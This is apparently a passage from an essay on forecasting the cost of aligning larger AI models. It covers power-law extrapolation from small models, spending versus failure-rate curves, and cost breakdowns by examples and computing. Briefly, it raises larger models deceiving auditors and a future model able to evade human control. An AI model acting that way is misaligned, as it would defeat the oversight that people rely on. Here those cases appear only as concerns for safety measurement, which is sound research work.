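A curve for today's models may not hold for future ones. Canale proved that if the total cost of alignment is a sum of several costs that grow at different rates, measurements on small models will underestimate the cost for large ones, because the slow-growing costs dominate at first and the fast-growing ones dominate later.

For example, suppose the cost for a model of size *N* is *N*^0.5 + 0.01 · *N*^1.5. The total is about 1.0 at size 1 and 3.5 at size 10. A power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 0.54 and gives a cost of about 41 at size 1,000. The actual cost at that size is 348, more than eight times as much.

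Canale's experiments show signs of this. For risky choices, the exponent was 0.48 across all model sizes but 0.71 without the models under 3 billion parameters, and it may have been close to 1 at the largest size. The cost could also grow more slowly than small models suggest if some failures disappear as models improve.

A kind of failure that appears only in larger models would cause a larger error than a bend in the curve. Small models may be unable to deceive an auditor or plan over several days, so their results can't show how hard it is to prevent such behaviour. The insecure-code experiments are a mild example, since someone who tested only the smallest models would have found almost nothing to correct.

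Developers can test the curve by using it to predict the cost for each new model before training, then publishing both the prediction and the result. Accurate predictions over several generations would give some reason to trust the curve for the next. They would still be weak evidence about the first model able to evade human control, because they would all concern models that could not.

### Where spending data help

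Spending is most useful when plotted against failure rate, as in the curves for models A and B. An outsider who learns only that a developer spent 100 units on alignment knows very little about how difficult it was. If the developer also reports held-out failure rates of 4% after 25 units and 2% after 100, the outsider can estimate that the rate halves each time spending quadruples, and that meeting the 1% standard will take about 400 units. Rates of 8.9% and 6.3% at the same spending levels would suggest about 160,000 units. A developer that saves copies of its model during training could collect these figures for little more than the cost of the audits.

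Money also lets people add up different kinds of alignment work, which may include examples from experts, computing, staff time and audits, but these need not change together. According to Canale's analysis of the spam filters, a model ten times as large needed about 0.38 times as many training examples but four times as much computing. Suppose correcting the small model costs $100. If $90 of that pays for examples and $10 for computing, correcting the larger model costs about $74. If the shares are reversed, it costs about $362. Whether the larger model costs more or less to align therefore depends on the prices of examples and computing.

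Developers should record how many examples, GPU-hours and hours of staff time they used, as well as how much they spent. Anyone could then recalculate the costs for different years at the same prices, so that a change in the price of chips or expert labour would not be mistaken for a change in the difficulty of alignment.
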